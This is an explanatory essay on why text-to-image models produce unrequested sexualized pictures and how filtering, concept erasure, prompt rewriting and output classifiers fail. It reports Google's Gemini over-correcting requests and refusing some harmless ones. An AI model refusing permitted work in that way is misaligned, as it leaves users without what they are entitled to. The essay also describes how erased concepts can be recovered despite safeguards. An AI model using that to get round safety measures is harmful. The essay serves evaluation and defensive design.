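In June 2024 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, and users soon posted pictures it had generated of women lying on grass with twisted bodies and misplaced limbs. Many users blamed the removal of nudity from the training data. This is plausible, because pictures of bare bodies show how limbs join a torso, and a nudity classifier may often flag pictures of people lying down. Stability AI had previously admitted that a filter caused problems with how Stable Diffusion 2.0 generated people.

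But Stable Diffusion 3.5, released in October 2024, drew people better even though its developers also describe filtering out sexual content, so filtering doesn't make such failures inevitable. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's failures could instead have come from its size, its training method or later safety training. Comparing copies of the model trained with and without the filter, as OpenAI did with GLIDE, would show how much the filter contributed. Nobody has published such a comparison, so the cause remains uncertain.

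If the filter was responsible, it replaced overrides with a different failure, an inability to draw a clothed woman lying on a beach towel.

### Erasing a concept from a trained model

Concept erasure changes a trained model so that it stops drawing a chosen thing. This takes much less computation than training a new model on filtered data. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) introduced ESD, an early method that needs no new images because the original model supplies the training targets.

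ESD starts with two copies of the model and changes only one of them. Both receive the same partly denoised picture. The unchanged copy predicts the noise once with the prompt "nudity" and once with an empty prompt. The edited copy then learns to make this prediction whenever it receives the prompt "nudity":

target = original prediction with the empty prompt − η × (original prediction for "nudity" − original prediction with the empty prompt)

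Training reduces the squared difference between the edited copy's prediction and this target. The number η sets the strength of the erasure and was 1 in the nudity experiment. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the original model predicts 0.20 with the empty prompt and 0.30 for "nudity". The target is 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10, so the word "nudity" now steers the edited model away from nudity. Ordinary guidance then strengthens this effect. At w = 7.5, it gives 0.20 + 7.5 × (0.10 − 0.20) = −0.55, if the prediction for the empty prompt hasn't changed.

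If pictures differed only in whether they showed nudity, the training would reduce how often the prompt "nudity" produces it from 90% of the time to about once in 22,000 pictures, even without guidance. This calculation doesn't apply to the prompt "a woman reading on a beach", because the training target covers only the word "nudity". Results for the beach prompt would change only if the two prompts rely on the same parts of the network.

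ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, which link the words of the prompt to the picture. ESD-u changes other layers, so its effects can spread further to prompts that don't mention nudity. The developers of ESD recommended ESD-u for nudity because Stable Diffusion often produced it when prompts didn't ask for it. *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024) questions whether changing the other layers is necessary. With a different training target, changing only the cross-attention layers reduced nudity much more than ESD-x did.

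Many studies test erasure on I2P, whose prompts mostly contain no offensive words. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) reports that a detection program found 646 exposed body parts in pictures from the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, between 18 and 23 after recent safety and erasure methods, and 15 after the paper's own method. Erasure evidently affects more than the word used in training. But the program counts body parts rather than pictures, so one nude figure can count several times and the totals can't be converted into a failure rate.

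The test can also miss failures that depend on the starting noise. The original ESD study generated one picture for each I2P prompt, so a prompt that produces nudity in one picture out of 20 would usually pass. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) therefore used 20 starting points for each of 100 prompts, and five people judged the resulting 2,000 pictures per method. When the paper's method was added to ESD and to another method, ACE, the combinations failed less often than any of the methods alone. An operator that generates many pictures should test each prompt more than once.

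### Whether the concept is gone or only harder to reach

A model might stop drawing something because it has lost the ability, or because the usual prompts no longer produce it. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) tested seven erasure methods to find out which happens. They erased ten objects, such as parachutes and churches, and three artists' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then used classifiers to check whether each concept reappeared.

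In one test of models edited to erase a concept, researchers added extra noise at every step of generation so that the picture could change in ways it normally would not. They repeated this several times and kept the picture closest to the erased concept. In another test, the original model completed the first 10 of 50 steps and the edited model finished the picture. The table shows how often the classifiers recognized the erased concept and how often they recognized other things the edited models were asked to draw.

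| Method | Ordinary prompt | Extra noise | Picture begun by the original model | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 21.9% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 30.7% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 27.7% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 11.0% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 2.7% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

UCE calculates new weights for the cross-attention layers directly. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model to generate the concept more often, then applies the opposite change to the original. Gradient ascent trains the model to make the concept less likely. All five methods appear to work with ordinary prompts, but only gradient ascent suppressed the concept in both of the other tests. It also did the most damage to unrelated concepts, which the model then generated recognizably only about half the time.

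Lu and colleagues conclude that UCE and the two versions of ESD mostly steer the model away from the concept, while gradient ascent removes more of the underlying knowledge. The methods don't divide neatly into these two groups, since some resisted one test and failed another. In a further test, the edited models filled in the missing part of a picture, and the classifier still recognized the concept in 62–69% of the results. This is hard to interpret because the classifier was given the whole picture and may have recognized the concept in the part that was already there.

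A routine change of settings can bring an erased concept back. This matters even to an operator who may not care whether the model has forgotten nudity as long as the pictures don't contain it. With the DDIM sampler, the edited models produced the erased concept close to 0% of the time. With DDPM, which adds fresh noise at every step, the rate was 13% for ESD-u and 20% for ESD-x. If Lu and colleagues kept the best of several pictures here too, the rate for a single picture would be lower. An operator should still repeat its tests after changing the sampler.

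*Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) also found that earlier methods had not truly erased their target concepts. For many methods and kinds of concept, the edited model could still produce a good picture of the erased concept from certain starting noise, and that noise was reasonably likely under the distribution that samplers normally draw from. Deliberate attempts to recover an erased concept often succeed, so erasure alone is weak protection against determined users.

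Lu and colleagues tested 13 concepts but not nudity, which could be harder to remove cleanly than a parachute because it overlaps with so much of what a model has learned about bodies. A model that no longer draws parachutes can still draw skies and people. Lu and colleagues also found that the more destructive methods tend to replace the erased concept with a neighboring one. For nudity, this could be a bikini, as it often was with Safe Latent Diffusion.

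A newer approach tries to avoid the side effects by leaving the model unchanged. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a method that steers image generation only when the unfinished picture starts to move towards unwanted content. It uses example pictures of each kind of unsafe content, along with safe counterparts, to decide what to steer away from and towards. On four nudity benchmarks, among other tests, it matched methods that retrain the model. The evaluation puts pictures that no longer fit the prompt in a separate category, so replacing a woman on a beach with an empty landscape doesn't count as a success.

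### Rewriting the prompt

An operator might want to change harmless prompts because they can produce suggestive pictures. The DALL·E 3 system card reports that this occasionally happened with the early version of the model, most noticeably for women. One such prompt described "an individual enjoying a leisurely picnic in the park", another described two men chasing a woman, and a third asked for a close view of a woman named Sarah with her mouth open and her arms folded as if in shock. None of these prompts mentioned clothes, so the pictures reflect the model's defaults rather than overridden instructions.

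In DALL·E 3, ChatGPT rewrote the prompts and could add missing details before the image model filled them in. In one system card example, the prompt asked for a woman playing the violin next to an Asian man with a guitar, and the model tended to make the woman Asian too. When the man was African, his description didn't affect the woman's appearance in this way. Details that a prompt leaves out can depend on the rest of the prompt, so a rewriting step should describe every attribute the operator cares about.

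OpenAI used this step mainly to vary the people in the pictures. In an early trial, most of the people were young, white and female, so OpenAI changed ChatGPT's instructions to describe a wider range of people. On an internal test of whether the rewritten prompts followed OpenAI's guidelines, the score rose from 60.8 to 64.0. A second rewrite by GPT-4 raised the score to 75.3, and a smaller model trained for the task reached 77.1. OpenAI launched without the second rewrite because it would have made the system slower and more complex. The scores are only useful for comparing versions, and they don't measure how rewriting affected clothing.

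Rewriting prompts also introduced new errors. ChatGPT sometimes added people to scenes that had none or gave human characteristics to things that weren't human, which OpenAI called over-grounding. Here the image model may have followed the rewritten prompt perfectly, but that prompt no longer matched the user's request.

Google's Gemini made a similar mistake in February 2024. Users who asked for German soldiers of 1943 received pictures that included Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms, and pictures of America's founders showed the same kind of mixture. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained in a blog post that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. He said the model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless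 requests.

The Gemini case shows the opposite problem, in which the operator's correction overrode both a learned association and the user's request. The model's training data would have made white soldiers the likely default, and the request implied them too. Raghavan did not say whether the tuning rewrote prompts or changed the model itself, but either method can cause this problem if the correction applies to every request.

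The publisher could make the same mistake with clothes. A rule that adds linen trousers and a long-sleeved shirt to every prompt would suit the woman reading on the beach, but not an Olympic swimmer. Under a better rule, the language model would add clothes only when the request doesn't determine what the person is wearing, and would refuse or ask the editor when the request conflicts with the publisher's standards. The model would then have to recognize what is implied in a request as well as what is explicit.

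### Checking the finished picture

An output check can work regardless of why the model produced a picture. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI built a classifier that combined CLIP's image encoder with a small model trained to recognize sexual content. An early version caught 1.6% of a set of 64 difficult pictures, many of which had only a small offensive area. OpenAI then pasted offensive pictures into harmless ones, covering a fifth of the area of each, and trained the classifier on the results. It also added harmless pictures with harmless patches, so that the classifier couldn't just learn to detect pasting. These changes, along with cleaner labels and a check of three overlapping parts of each picture, raised the share caught to 78.1%.

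When the classifier flagged a picture, the system ran the prompt again and used the classifier to steer the new picture away from sexual content, a form of classifier guidance. After all its changes, OpenAI measured a rate of 0.7% on harmless prompts chosen because they might lead to suggestive pictures. The company gives no rate for the early version, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The rate for ordinary prompts was probably lower, because most of them are less likely to lead to such pictures.

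A classifier can have the same association as the generator it is supposed to check. Leu and colleagues tested two others besides LAION's, again on pictures assumed to be safe:

| Classifier | Web photographs: women | Web photographs: men | Everyday scenes: women | Everyday scenes: men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION's classifier | 18.5% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| NSFW-CNN | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
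| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

The wrongly flagged women were mostly doing ordinary things such as playing sports, eating or posing for a camera. To find the cause, Leu and colleagues mapped which parts of a picture most affected each decision. LAION's classifier relied mainly on faces, especially women's. In one picture, a woman's face affected the decision most, even though the man next to her was showing much more skin. Stable Diffusion's checker had a much smaller gender gap, but it also flagged sausages and donuts, apparently because of their shapes.

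Harmless pictures can make up most of what a check blocks. Suppose 5 in every 1,000 generated pictures of women show nudity. A classifier that catches all five but also flags 18.5% of the others would block 189 pictures, 97% of them harmless. If it flagged 5.5% of the others, as Stable Diffusion's checker does, it would block about 60, 92% of them harmless. A check can also affect some prompts more than others. CVPR Daily, the newspaper of a computer-vision conference, reported in 2023 that "Asian woman" could produce a black image in Stable Diffusion because the checker had blocked the picture.

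The audit by Leu and colleagues shows that these classifiers are biased against women, but not how much nudity they miss. The researchers did not measure that because they had no suitable collection of sexual pictures and considered it ethically problematic to obtain one. The audit also doesn't cover OpenAI's classifier, which has a similar design to LAION's. If OpenAI's classifier also relied on women's faces, steering image generation away from what it flagged could change or remove the woman instead of covering her.

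Users report similar drawbacks in current products. In *Nano Banana Pro*, a thread on Google's developer forum, people who make fashion advertising complained that the system often blocked prompts with words such as "bikini" and "swimwear". They don't say what share of their requests failed. The publisher would have a different problem with such a check, because it also needs to block unrequested pictures of swimwear. It could write its own check for ordinary clothes, for example by using a vision-language model to identify what the people in each picture are wearing.

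### When several checks fail together

In March 2024 Shane Jones, an engineer at Microsoft, warned the company's board and the US Federal Trade Commission about Copilot Designer, an image tool that ran on DALL·E 3. CNBC reported on his letters and on pictures the tool had produced. Jones wrote that the prompt "car accident" alone sometimes produced pictures that included a sexually objectified woman.

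OpenAI had described the same kind of failure five months earlier and reported a rate of 0.7% even for prompts likely to cause it. Jones gave no failure rate, so his examples don't contradict that figure. The products also had different safeguards, and Microsoft may not have used OpenAI's classifier or its second attempt with steering.

Multiple safeguards help less with unrequested content than their number suggests. The prompt "car accident" gives no grounds for a filter to block it or a language model to refuse it. The remaining safeguards are the image model's training, the wording of the rewritten prompt and the check on the finished picture, which is the last chance to catch the content before the customer sees it.

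Jones's prompt excluded nothing, so the pictures in his example didn't override any of his instructions. They may still have broken an operator's constraint. Microsoft's cloud service added a safety message to every DALL·E 3 prompt, and Copilot Designer may have done the same. Checking this would require the rewritten prompts, which the reports don't include.

### What the makers of current models report

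OpenAI's recent system cards include figures for sexual content, but only for prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a test with 3,112 such prompts, covering all kinds of forbidden content. In the standard mode, 685 of the pictures broke the rules. The check on prompts would have caught 77% of these and the check on pictures 87%. Together, they would have missed 27, or 3.9%.

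Without the prompt check, the picture check missed 87 of the 685, or 12.7%, about three times as many. The higher figure is the better guide for a harmless prompt that leads to a sexual picture, though the pictures in this test may have been easier or harder to recognize than those from harmless prompts. In the mode that reasons before drawing, fewer pictures broke the rules (6.7%, compared with 22.0%) because the language model turned many of the requests into safe ones. The picture check missed 23% of the pictures that did break the rules in this mode.

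For ChatGPT Images 2.5, released in September 2026, OpenAI reports results for sexual content separately. The larger of its two models produced a safe picture for 10.4% of the prompts, the safeguards blocked 89.1%, and 0.52% led to a forbidden picture that a user would have seen. Images 2.0 produced such forbidden pictures for 2.07% of the prompts. The two rates correspond to 1 and 4 pictures from 193 prompts, so the difference could easily be due to chance. OpenAI also warns that the results don't measure how often such pictures occur in normal use.

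Google's model cards come closer to the question but contain no numbers. The *Imagen 4 Model Card* (2025) lists "over-sexualization" separately from explicit content among the things Google tested for. It also lists failures "through benign use" as a category of risk. The only result it gives is that Imagen 4 did as well as or better than Imagen 3 across the safety tests. The newer *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) list data filtering, further training and output filters as safeguards against sexually explicit content, but don't report how often such content appears.

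Microsoft's model cards also give no rate for sexual pictures from harmless prompts. *MAI-Image-2 Model Card* (2026) says that attacks by the company's own testers succeeded much less often after several rounds of repairs, and that the attacks that still worked usually took considerable effort. *MAI-Image-2.6 / MAI-Image-2.6-Flash Model Card* (2026), which covers a later version, warns that image models can produce "harmful or unexpected content" and reports that safety was similar to the previous version's.

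Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX models, combines data filtering with further training that suppresses certain concepts. The company's *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) reports that this training reduced failures by 77–98% in tests that attempted to create abusive sexual images. People judged the images, which makes the result more trustworthy than a classifier's count. But a model that refuses to undress a real person might still put a fictional woman in a low-cut dress when the prompt only mentions a picnic.

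Independent researchers have measured how often people see sexual content in pictures from prompts that don't ask for it. In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, raters judged 78% of the pictures from two image models to be neither sexualized nor nude, leaving about 22% that they saw as one or the other to some degree. That share is far above OpenAI's 0.7%, but the studies used different models, prompts and definitions. Many of the paper's prompts described people as attractive or ugly, which may have led the models to emphasize people's bodies.
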